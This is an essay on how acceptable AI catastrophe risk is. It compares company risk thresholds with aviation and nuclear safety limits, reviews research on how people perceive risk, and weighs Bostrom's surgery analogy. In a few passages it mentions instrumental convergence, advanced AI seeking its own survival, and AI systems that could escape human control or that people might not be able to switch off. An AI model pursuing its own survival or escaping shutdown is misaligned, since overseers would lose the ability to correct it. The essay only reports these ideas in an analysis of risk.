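Companies also rarely combine their thresholds into a view of the total risk. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which rated a model in four areas and took the highest rating as the overall one. A model rated "High" in all four areas got the same overall rating as a model rated "High" in only one. Ziosi and colleagues found that most frameworks still had no clear way to add up different risks. Companies also often left out the safety margins, called for in the European Union's code of practice, that allow for tests underestimating a model or safeguards failing.

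Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. But Ziosi and colleagues found that companies choose different baselines, including the world before the model, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model, and that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in risk. For example, if the yearly chance of a terrible cyberattack is 0.1%, a company might be allowed to release any model that adds no more than 0.01 percentage points to the current level. Twenty releases by various companies could each add the full 0.01 points and pass this test, yet together they would triple the chance to 0.3%.

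European transport regulators also use a baseline, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Each improvement therefore raises the standard for the next system, whereas each dangerous AI release can lower the standard for later AI releases.

### Whether AI should have numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. A company that measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units can see where its safety budget does the most good. Setting the limit before testing a model makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. With risk thresholds, regulators would not have to predict which safeguards will work on future systems.

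Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want existing safety standards to apply to AI, especially in weapons and critical infrastructure. They cite the engineer Chauncey Starr, who helped found risk analysis and proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. He thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide which are tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both. Their case is strongest where AI replaces part of a machine that already has a safety limit. If an AI system helps steer an aircraft, for example, passengers have no reason to tolerate more failures from it than from the equipment it replaced.

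The main argument against numerical limits for AI is that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. Aircraft engineers can show that a failure is rare enough without a billion hours of flying, because they can calculate its probability from the failure rates of parts. If a crash requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance is one in 10 billion per hour. Nobody has such failure rates for the parts of an AI catastrophe, or knows whether the safeguards against one would fail independently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) accepts that estimates for rare or novel disasters may give only a very broad range, but still favours "good, not perfect" thresholds with generous safety margins. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit would reward companies for producing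 low estimates. Partly for this reason, they want the numbers to inform decisions without determining them.

A safety limit borrowed from another industry also reflects a judgement about that industry's benefits. The NRC set its goals partly by comparing nuclear power with coal, another way to make electricity, and AI has no such obvious substitute. Maritime regulators adjusted for the difference in benefits by calculating aviation's benefit per death, measured by airline revenue, and applying the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, since much of the value of a scientific discovery is never captured in a company's revenue.

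How much the poor estimates matter depends partly on who has the burden of proof. A ten-year risk of extinction would have to be below about 0.1% to meet even the UK's upper limit on risk to individuals. A researcher who puts the risk between 1% and 25% can conclude without a better estimate that AI fails this test, while a sceptic who puts it at 0.01% thinks that AI passes. No accident record can show which of them is right. This uncertainty counts against release if developers must show that the risk is below the limit, as aircraft manufacturers must and as Häggström thinks AI companies should, but it allows release if regulators must show that the risk is above the limit.

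Regulators can set safety requirements even when they can't calculate the probability of failure, as the FAA does for emergency equipment. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic would be a natural one for AI regulators to borrow. An AI company could not then rely entirely on training a model to refuse dangerous requests, even if it believed that training was very unlikely to fail.

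## How dread, unfamiliarity and controllability shape judgments of risk

Tying a new safety limit to the risks people already live with, as the NRC does, assumes that people have in some sense agreed to those risks. Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) built a method on that assumption, treating accident statistics as a record of the dangers that society had found worth accepting. When psychologists later asked people about similar dangers, the answers did not fit the pattern Starr had found, and they depended partly on how dreadful or unfamiliar each danger seemed.

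### Starr's thousandfold gap

For each activity, Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars, then plotted one against the other. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list his main findings. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. People seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

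Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, and for involuntary ones with roughly the sixth power. The curves crossed, so the gap between them was not constant. The involuntary curve was also based on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily.

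A single assumption could greatly change where an activity fell on Starr's graph. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave only about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the third power of the benefit, a tenfold cut in the benefit lowers it a thousandfold, which would be enough to move electricity from the involuntary curve to the voluntary one.

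Starr also thought car travel had spread as it became safer, until its risk levelled off near the death rate from disease. Otway and Cohen pointed out that while car use rose about sevenfold, real incomes rose about fourfold, so more people may simply have been able to afford cars. They didn't trust their own curves either, because they had so few data points, and they noted that Starr had attached caveats to his.

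His sorting of activities is also awkward for the plane argument. People who contrast flying with AI usually say that passengers choose to fly, but Starr's data counted commercial flights as an involuntary risk. (What moral weight that choice should carry is a separate question.)

### Asking people directly

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online.

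In both studies, some participants first rated only the benefits of each activity to society, and others rated only its risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item twice as risky got 20. All participants then said whether each activity's current risk was acceptable, and if not, how many times safer it should be or riskier it could be. Finally, they rated every activity on nine seven-point scales, such as how new the risk was and how far a person could avoid harm through skill or care.

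In 1978, Fischhoff and his colleagues found that half of participants' judgments were that an activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable and 10% that it could be riskier. This is a serious problem for Starr's method, because it suggests that people don't approve of many of the risks they live with. Participants did allow more risk where they saw more benefit, but the correlation between the two was only 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. For a given benefit, they would tolerate more risk if it was voluntary, and also if it was familiar, controllable, immediate or precisely known.

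The 2013 participants ranked the hazards by risk in much the same order as the 1970s participants, with a correlation of 0.83. But they were more satisfied with current safety, and said an activity should be safer in only 26% of their judgments. The link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. On average, they thought motor vehicles should be five to eight times safer and nuclear power about two and a half times safer, while commercial aviation could be slightly riskier. They gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average found their current risk about acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber think some hazards really have become safer since the 1970s, but they warn that the two samples were small and drawn from different kinds of people.

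### From nine scales to two factors

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic argued that people's ratings of hazards on many scales reflect a few underlying dimensions, because the hazards' average scores on different scales tend to be correlated. In ratings from 2013, hazards that seemed poorly known to the people exposed also seemed poorly known to science, with a correlation of 0.85, and hazards that seemed hard to control also tended to seem involuntary.

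Factor analysis combines overlapping scales into a smaller number of factors. Each scale has a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the scale follows the factor. In the 2013 data, one factor had loadings of 0.90 for a gut feeling of dread, 0.88 for lack of control, 0.85 for killing many people at once, 0.67 for being fatal and 0.65 for being involuntary. Slovic called this factor dread risk. The other, which he called unknown risk, had loadings of 0.98 for being unknown to those exposed, 0.88 for newness, 0.85 for being unknown to science and 0.83 for delayed effects. The two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales, compared with 80% in 1978.

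Slovic mapped 81 hazards using 18 scales. Nuclear reactor accidents scored very high on both dread and unfamiliarity, while commercial aviation scored high on dread but was fairly well known. Microwave ovens seemed unfamiliar but not very dreadful, and bicycles were low on both factors. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* notes that researchers have repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

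The table gives some of the 2013 averages. Apart from perceived risk, every column uses a scale from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Kills many at once | Controllable | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
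| Food colouring | 17 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Bicycles | 20 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.2 |

People can dread one hazard more than another yet judge it less risky. Participants dreaded aviation far more than driving but gave driving the higher risk score, which fits the accident statistics. Across all 30 hazards, though, the more dreaded ones tended to get higher risk scores. The two factors together predicted about 60% of the variation in the average risk scores.

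Of two equally dreaded hazards, the less familiar one tended to get the lower risk score, although people often assume that unfamiliarity makes a hazard seem riskier. The choice of hazards may explain this, since many of the unfamiliar ones were mild, such as food colouring, and many of the familiar ones were deadly, such as handguns. A technology that is both new and possibly lethal to everyone resembles neither group, so the result can't show that people would fear AI less because they don't understand it.

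The evidence on control is weaker than the factor suggests. Lack of control correlates closely with dread, but in the 1978 study it had almost no correlation with perceived risk (−0.04). When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine scales into one model, more controllable hazards came out as riskier. That estimate is unreliable because the scales overlap and there were only 30 hazards, but neither study shows that lack of control by itself makes a hazard seem more dangerous.

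A hazard's position on the two factors can also change. In 1978 nuclear power stood out on both dread and unknown risk. In 2013 it ranked only tenth on unknown risk but still had the highest average rating for gut-level dread. People had apparently become used to nuclear power but still dreaded it. Commercial aviation was still second on the dread factor, but it had moved closer to the other hazards as flying became safer.

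Dread may also change which policies people choose. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes an experiment in which people read about the emissions and health risks of each technology, then designed an imaginary low-carbon power supply that would halve emissions by 2050. The researchers estimated that the public might support much more nuclear power if dread disappeared and opinions followed the actual risks more closely. It remains unclear whether dread is a mistake here or a sensible response to something the health figures omit.

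### Accidents as signals

Slovic also used the map to explain why some accidents with few victims have enormous effects. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the grief of those involved, because railways are familiar and people learn almost nothing new about them from the wreck. A small accident at a reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can seem like a warning that the technology is less safe than its operators believed, and that something much worse may follow. Slovic called this an accident's signal value.

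His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time, and scientists expected few if any later cancer deaths. Yet it led to stricter and more expensive regulation and stronger public opposition to nuclear power, and its costs spread far beyond the company that owned the plant. An analyst who counted only deaths and damage to the reactor would have missed most of these costs.

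According to Slovic, hazards high on both dread and unknown risk have the greatest signal value. If people see advanced AI this way, an AI accident with few deaths could change public opinion more than a year of road deaths. People who then demanded new rules for AI but not for roads might still value lives equally in both cases, and think they had learnt more from the AI accident.

### What the averages hide

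Slovic's map compares hazards using a group's average opinion. It can explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but it may not explain why one woman fears nuclear power more than her neighbour does. If she gives it a risk score of 90 and he gives it 30, a formula that predicts 60 matches their average but is wrong by 30 points for each of them.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pressed this criticism in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000). He argued that the method's impressive results come largely from analysing averages, and that the usual factors explain only about a fifth of the variation in individual people's ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber similarly accept that the averages in their own study can make each person's judgments look more consistent than they are.

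The two factors also don't always take the same form. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied the nine scales to COVID-19 and mpox, among other risks. Ratings of catastrophic impact, dread and fatality consistently went together, as did ratings of how unknown a risk was to the public and to scientists. But for half of the risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Calling pandemics "dreaded" in Slovic's sense may therefore combine two attitudes that people hold separately.

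### Where AI falls on the map

There is little evidence about where AI belongs on Slovic's map of risks. Researchers have studied attitudes to AI extensively, but superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, seems to have no established place on the map beside nuclear power and pandemics. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* covers 64 studies and concentrates on systems built for limited tasks. Most of the research concerns health, consumer behaviour and finance. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* applies Slovic's approach, but only to self-driving cars, whose accidents kill a few people at a time.

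Judged only by the features of the scenario, extinction through AI would rank above nuclear power on dread and high on unknown risk. It would be as catastrophic and as fatal as possible, hardly anyone exposed could avoid it by being careful, and it would be new. But this placement doesn't measure what people feel when they hear "artificial intelligence", which may make them think of a chatbot that gives wrong answers to homework questions.

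General surveys suggest that Americans have no single strong reaction to AI. A survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025 found that they saw both risks and benefits in it, much as people had in 2022 (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). An average like this could come from many mildly uneasy people, or from one alarmed group and one enthusiastic group. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) looks for groups with different patterns of concern in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 US adults.

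Familiarity seems to affect how people judge the risks of AI. *Between AI fear and digital agency* reports on a survey experiment with 1,800 people about generative AI, which produces text and images. People who were comfortable with technology saw less risk that generative AI would spread misinformation and harm democracy, while people who were unfamiliar with it were more afraid. Using the technology may make people less afraid, or fearful people may avoid using it.

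Among experts, the relation ran the other way for knowledge of AI safety research. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI and found that the least worried tended to know least about this research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The correlation doesn't show that learning about such ideas makes experts worried, since people who already worry are more likely to read about them. Field also surveyed only about ten safety researchers and recruited most of them through a single fellowship.

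Field's respondents divided mainly over control. One group saw AI as a tool that people can direct, and the other as an agent that may escape their control. On a five-point scale of agreement with the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. In the 1978 study, control meant something different, whether a person exposed to a hazard could avoid harm by skill or care. An airline passenger has almost no control in that sense, though the pilot has a great deal. Field's experts disagreed about whether anyone can control AI as a pilot controls a plane.

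## When dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control are good reasons

Ratings of dread and unfamiliarity predict fairly well which hazards people call risky, but they don't show whether people are right to be more cautious about those hazards. Some scholars treat this extra caution as a mistake that leads to more deaths, and others think it expresses values that a count of deaths leaves out.

### Mistakes or values

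The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against letting dread guide judgments of risk. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. They then worry about remote dangers and press governments for rules that cost a lot and achieve little. One of his critics, writing in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), says his remedy was to give expert agencies outside day-to-day politics as much power over risk as possible.

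Slovic holds that ordinary people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, because they also care about matters such as who bears a danger and whether it could kill many people at once. Two philosophers have defended related views. Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that expert risk assessments also contain value judgments, and Sabine Roeser argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation can alert people to what is morally wrong with a risk.

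In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that Sunstein's programme would detach the law from citizens' ideas of a good society. In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein answered that cultural differences over risk are products of limited human reasoning, partly because people pick up fears from those around them. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic replied that worldviews shape expert judgments too, and that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing what the public thinks.

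Sunstein and his critics disagree less than this exchange suggests. In his 2002 essay, Sunstein concedes that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. He objects only when they ignore how likely an outcome is, and people can hold the values his critics defend without doing that. Someone who thinks a death from radiation is ten times as bad as a death from smoke should still worry roughly half as much about radiation if the chance of dying from it halves.

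### Road deaths after September 2001

The standard example of fear leading to deaths is the shift from flying to driving after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gigerenzer first estimated 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of that year. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the estimate to twelve months by comparing the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for 1996 to 2000, allowing for the slightly higher numbers of early 2001. This gave 1,505 extra fatal crashes, which he converted to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers and crew who died on the four planes.

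Other estimates are higher. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all, to travellers' response to the attacks. *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying* (Sivak and Flannagan, 2004) estimated 1,018 deaths in three months, which is nearly the same monthly rate. It also found that pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra victims. Like the rise on local roads, that doesn't fit a simple switch from flying to driving.

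One group of critics denied that Americans drove more than usual in late 2001. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) summarises their objections. Gigerenzer had found that driving in late 2001 was almost 3% above the year before, but the average yearly rise from 1970 to 2004 was 2.91%. The critics found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where there was no matching rise in driving but more drivers received citations for alcohol or drugs. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse. If so, fear caused deaths by impairing people's driving, not by making them misjudge the risk of flying.

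Gigerenzer and a colleague responded by comparing individual states. In late 2001, people drove an average of 27.2 more miles a month than a year earlier, compared with an increase of 9.9 miles in earlier years. The increase was largest in states with more highways and cars per person. Traffic deaths rose with the extra driving, not with closeness to New York. This is good evidence that people drove more, but it doesn't show why, since new security checks had also made flying less convenient. Nobody recorded which drivers had given up a flight, and *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of the first estimate, asks whether the argument commits the ecological fallacy, which means inferring what individuals did from totals for whole groups.

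Suppose some people did switch from flying to driving. Gigerenzer notes that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking one nonstop flight, so a 600-mile drive is about 50 times as dangerous as the flight it replaces. A traveller who drove that far to avoid being killed had to believe that flying had become more than 50 times as dangerous as before. That belief was not absurd in the first days, when nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow. It was much harder to defend by the summer of 2002, yet about four-fifths of the extra crashes Gigerenzer estimated happened after the end of 2001.

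People who avoid something out of fear don't always switch to something more dangerous. After bombs on commuter trains killed about 200 people in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, journeys on the underground were 7.1% below forecast and cycling was 10.6% above forecast. Ayton and colleagues estimated that 214 more cyclists than expected were injured or killed in the second half of that year, but they found no rise in casualties from car accidents.

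### Nuclear power and coal

People dread nuclear power far more than its death toll would suggest. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03. The nuclear figure comes from dividing an assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima by the world's nuclear electricity production from 1965 to 2021.

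Both figures are uncertain. The coal figure comes from a 2007 study of European plants, which have strict pollution controls, and newer research suggests that the worldwide rate could be four to nine times higher. The Chernobyl toll depends on how many later cancers one attributes to the accident. But even if it had killed 50,000 people instead of 433, nuclear power would still have caused about 45 times fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal. Nuclear accidents would have had to kill about 2.4 million people to match coal's death rate.

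We can roughly test whether values can explain a preference for coal over nuclear power. Someone who counts a death from a reactor accident as ten times as bad as a death from coal smoke should still prefer nuclear power by a wide margin. She would have to count it as more than 800 times as bad to prefer coal. Few people would endorse that weight if they saw it written down, and anyone who did would have to apply it to other dreaded accidents too.

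A better defence of dread is that a good safety record may not yet include the worst accident. Hydropower has killed about 1.3 people per terawatt-hour since 1965, but almost all of them died in 1975, when the Banqiao dam in China failed and killed about 171,000 people. Without that accident the rate would be 0.04, about the same as for nuclear power. An engineer who had judged dams by the rest of their record would have underestimated the danger about thirtyfold. This defence is sound in general, but it doesn't justify preferring coal to nuclear power, because coal would still be far deadlier even if the nuclear figure were thirty times too low.

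After Fukushima, Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly records from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile.

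If a major accident would cost €500 billion (an invented figure), closing the plants pays for itself only if it prevents at least a 0.6% chance of such an accident each year on the lower estimate, or 1.6% on the higher one. That is a rate of one major accident every 60 to 170 years from the closed plants alone. If a defender of the closures counts the accident as ten times as bad because it is so dreadful, one every 600 to 1,700 years would be enough to justify closing them. The dispute is then about reactor safety and whether a tenfold weight is reasonable, and she can argue her side of both questions without misunderstanding probability.

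### Paying to avoid a dreaded death

Economists have tried to measure how much extra weight people give to dreaded deaths by asking what they would pay to reduce different risks. The answers are hard to interpret because the amounts often barely change with the size of the risk. In one study that Sunstein describes, people offered about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million.

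A dread premium could appear where none exists if people name the same sum for any small risk. Suppose a man would pay $20 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of dying on the road, and $20 to remove a one in 10 million risk of dying in a terrorist attack. Dividing each payment by the risk gives $2 million per death avoided on the road and $200 million per death avoided from terrorism. He seems to think a death from terrorism is a hundred times as bad, but he may only have thought of both risks as small. To isolate dread, researchers have to offer the same reduction in risk for each hazard and allow for the baseline risk, which is how likely people already were to die of that cause.

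In a 2006 study called *Dread Risks*, Susan Chilton and colleagues separated the effect of dread from that of baseline risk. They found that dread raised the value people put on preventing some kinds of death, but that a low baseline risk tended to pull it back down. Later work on cancer has given mixed results. W. Kip Viscusi and colleagues estimated in 2014 that Americans put about 21% more value on avoiding a death from cancer than on avoiding a sudden accidental death. That premium is easy to defend, since cancer often brings a long illness, but it is far smaller than the weight of more than 800 that would make coal preferable to nuclear power.

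Dread can also make people less sensitive to probability. Sunstein reports an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. For the penalty, the median payment was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Disliking shocks is reasonable, but it doesn't justify paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of one and only $3 more to avoid a near certainty.

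### When dread tracks scale or suffering

Dread is a good reason for caution when it depends on how many people a hazard could kill or how much they would suffer. A regulator who is averse to catastrophes can use dread this way, and so can a patient who fears a slow death more than a quick one. We can test a person's dread by asking whether it would shrink if the worst accident were smaller, or if it were a thousand times less likely. If the dread would stay the same in both cases, it doesn't depend on how great the danger is.

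Even unfounded fear is unpleasant, though, and a government may reasonably spend something to relieve it. Sunstein accepts such spending where reassurance fails and the relief is worth the cost. This reasoning treats the fear itself as a harm, so it would justify a visible security guard at an airport, for example, but not a belief that the airport is dangerous.

### When unfamiliarity leaves something to learn

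An unfamiliar hazard may deserve more caution than a familiar one even if the best estimate of the risk is the same for both. Suppose a project would gain 10 units if it goes well and lose 500 units in a disaster. For one version of the project, long experience shows that the chance of disaster is 1%. For the other, engineers think there is a 90% chance that it is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that its risk of disaster is 10%, so the average risk is also 1%.

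| | Familiar project | Unfamiliar project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0% or 10% |
| Average chance | 1% | 1% |
| Value of going ahead now | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Value if research reveals the true chance first | 4.9 | 9.0 |

If the engineers have to decide today, the two projects are equally good. But if they can find out first whether the unfamiliar one is dangerous, they can cancel it in the one case in ten where it is, and keep the benefit in the other nine. Finding this out is worth 4.1 units to them, so they should delay the project if the research costs less than that. Waiting is more valuable if the harm would be irreversible. More research on the familiar project would gain them nothing.

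This is a reason to investigate an unfamiliar hazard, but not always a reason to refuse it. If the bad case carried a 50% chance of disaster, the average risk would be 5% and the engineers should refuse the project today, but after research they would still go ahead nine times in ten. The argument also fails if the engineers can learn the true risk only by taking it.

For unfamiliarity to be a good reason for caution, the people who study the hazard must also be uncertain about it. A nervous passenger may not know how a wing keeps a plane in the air, but airlines know the risk quite precisely from millions of flights, so she should rely on their records. With AI, even the researchers disagree widely about the risk. If research could show which of them are right, unfamiliarity would be a good reason to do that research before building the most powerful systems.

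Sunstein makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. People might then do well to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. The rule gives no guidance if the worst outcomes are equally bad. To apply it, someone who thinks humanity could also go extinct without advanced AI, perhaps through a pandemic, would have to explain why extinction by one route is worse than by the other.

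### When lack of control means fewer corrections

Lack of control is a reason for caution when it leaves fewer chances to notice and correct an error. Suppose a dangerous mistake occurs on one trip in 100, and three independent checks each catch nine mistakes in ten. Then one trip in 100,000 ends in disaster. With only one check, it would be one in 1,000. The risk is the same whether the traveller or somebody else does the checking.

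An airline passenger controls nothing, but pilots, air traffic controllers and regulators can all correct mistakes. A driver can steer and feels safer, although the Embry-Riddle researchers estimate in GOOD that an hour in a car is about 74 times as deadly as an hour on an airliner. The feeling of control doesn't closely match actual control. Gigerenzer points out that the person sitting beside the driver also has little control but typically feels little fear.

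People can also easily count lack of control twice. If a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% partly because she thinks nobody could switch off a system that had escaped, her estimate already accounts for lack of control. She can't then argue that lack of control makes a 10% risk from AI worse than a 10% risk from something else. She also can't argue that scale makes it worse if she has already counted everyone who would die. Lack of control is a separate reason for concern only when it affects something the estimate leaves out, such as whether people could still change course after an early warning.

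### Fear and calm about AI

Some fear of AI fails these tests. In *Death by AI*, the psychologist Paul Bloom discusses the reaction in San Francisco after a driverless taxi killed a well-known neighbourhood cat. He thinks people who want such taxis off the streets should first ask whether the taxis kill more people than human drivers do, and he thinks the data show that they kill fewer. He suggests imagining a city where taxis have always driven themselves. If someone proposed a switch to human drivers that would kill five more people a year, most of us would want a very good reason. A driverless taxi can kill only a few people at a time, and companies can compare its record with that of other cars. Engineers can also correct a fault across the whole fleet, although every car may share the fault until they do.

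Bloom's method needs a record of deaths and an alternative to compare it with. It works for taxis, and it could work for medical advice if researchers tested chatbots against doctors. It can't settle the argument over extinction, where there is no record. Sceptics sometimes accuse people who worry about extinction of probability neglect. Sunstein mostly meant ignoring how small a probability is, and 10% isn't small, so sceptics have to show that the real chance is much lower, which is what the two sides disagree about.

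Refusing to board the imaginary plane however small the risk is also poor evidence that someone neglects probability, since a safer flight may be available. A better test would be to ask someone who wants to stop AI development whether she would still want to if her estimate of the risk fell from 10% to one in a million. If she says yes, she should be able to give a reason, such as thinking that AI's benefits are worth very little.

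People's calm about a risk can be as unfounded as their fear. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein wants to combat neglect as well as hysteria. He thinks people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases that went wrong. He notes in his earlier essay that people on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. People also tend to sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe" and to treat small risks as zero. It may be sensible for one person to ignore a one-in-500,000 risk of death, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 will die.

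Using a chatbot every day for two years without harm is weak evidence that later AI systems will be safe. Hubinger, for example, thinks the risk from today's models is low and worries about later ones, so he too would expect today's chatbots to be mostly harmless. Two uneventful years are about equally likely whether or not he is right about later systems. They do count against the prediction that ordinary chatbots would already have caused a catastrophe.

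## Benefits and the cost of refusing

Someone can think that a 10% chance of catastrophe is very large and still accept it, if refusing would be worse. The passenger in the plane argument loses only a trip by staying at home. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people would lose far more by refusing to build superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

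### An operation for a fatal disease

Bostrom describes a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass she might live for several more months, and her chance of dying on any given day is small but rising. The operation could kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. Whether she should have it, and when, depends on how cautious she is, how much she cares about the distant future, how much better she would feel afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

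Everyone alive is a patient in this comparison, since about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does. He thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases, reverse ageing, and help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons.

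The surgery comparison is fairer than the plane comparison because it counts what people lose by refusing. However, it still makes the risk from AI look more acceptable than it is. Surgeons know how often a bypass kills because they have performed many, but nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. Unlike the heart patient, who has months to live, a healthy twenty-year-old can expect to live for decades without superintelligence. A failed operation also kills only the patient, whereas a superintelligence could kill everyone.

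### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, roughly the gap between a world life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant rate, people would live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, more years on average.

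If the launch kills everyone with probability x, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%, which is the break-even formula with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. Bostrom also gives a general version that allows for how good life is as well as how long it lasts. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and equal quality, the formula gives 97% again. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be one third. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be two thirds.

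Even one third is far above the 10% in the plane argument. But the formula assumes that a successful launch is certain to bring the longer lives, and that people value a year in the distant future as much as next year. The table changes these assumptions while keeping the quality of life equal.

| What a successful launch brings | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years for certain | 97% |
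| 60 years for certain | 33% |
| One chance in ten of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% |
| 1,400 years for certain, with each future year counting 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| One chance in ten of 1,400 years, otherwise 40, with the same discounting | 7% |

The 3% discount rate, which Bostrom himself uses, makes an expected 1,400 years worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years worth about 18. Doubt about the longer lives and discounting each leave the limit on acceptable risk well above 10% alone, but together they push it below 10%. If a successful launch also doubled the quality of life, whether or not it made lives longer, that limit would rise to about 54%. So whether a 10% risk is worth taking can depend on ordinary disagreements about medicine and patience, even among people who consider only their own lives.

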